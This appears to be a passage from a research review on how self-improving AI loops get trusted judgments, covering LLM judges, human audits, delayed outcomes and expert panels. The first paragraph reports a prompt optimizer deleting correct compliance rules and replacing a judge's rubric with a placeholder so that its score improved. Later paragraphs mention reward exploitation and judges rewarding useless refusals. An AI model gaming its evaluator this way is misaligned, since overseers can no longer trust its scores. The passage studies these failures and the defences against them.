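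Trusted answers can be wrong too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops in which a model rewrites prompts, mostly for contract review, to raise a judge's score. One corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. In another case, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it filled in a rating of 3 each time. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the human average. Wahi now keeps a fixed set of test cases away from the optimizer and raises a warning when scores improve on the training cases but not on the test cases.

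### Standards for questions without a key

Advice, essays and moral questions have no answer key, so a developer needs another source of trusted judgments for them. Nearly all the evidence comes from other kinds of tasks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed self-improving agents, excluding pure training methods, and found only three whose improvement depended mainly on an expert rubric or review with no answer key.

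Human audits are the simplest option. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, reading 60 random answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and successful tricks usually become much more common than that. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people noticed useless refusals that strong judges had rated highly. Wang and colleagues used a blinded audit to help establish when exploitation began in the experiments with planted rubric biases. Rentschler and Roberts recommend regular audits for high-stakes uses, but they did not test how often audits are needed. Audits are also much less likely to catch a gradual drift toward overconfidence or blandness, because each answer may look acceptable by itself.

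Delayed outcomes can show whether a judgment was useful. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) applies this idea to a critic of website code. The critic reads the requirements and the code without running the page, and it earns reward partly for identifying which requirements the page fails in a real browser. Later in training, it also earns reward if a revision based on its critique works better. For advice, the equivalent would be asking people months later whether it had helped. That signal would be slow, noisy and affected by other events. It would also leave moral questions open, because people who agree about what happened can still disagree about whether it was right.

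Expert panels have the strongest record, mainly because of DeepSeekMath-V2, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. The researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed until they discussed the proposals. On a moral question, a panel's verdict partly defines the standard, so the choice of panel members matters as much as their number. A small panel can also calibrate a larger group of models, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with medical and science experts, one criterion at a time. They acknowledged that the models might still share errors with the judges they were checking. No published experiment appears to have repeated the 1% test using a panel's judgments of advice or ethics instead of an answer key.
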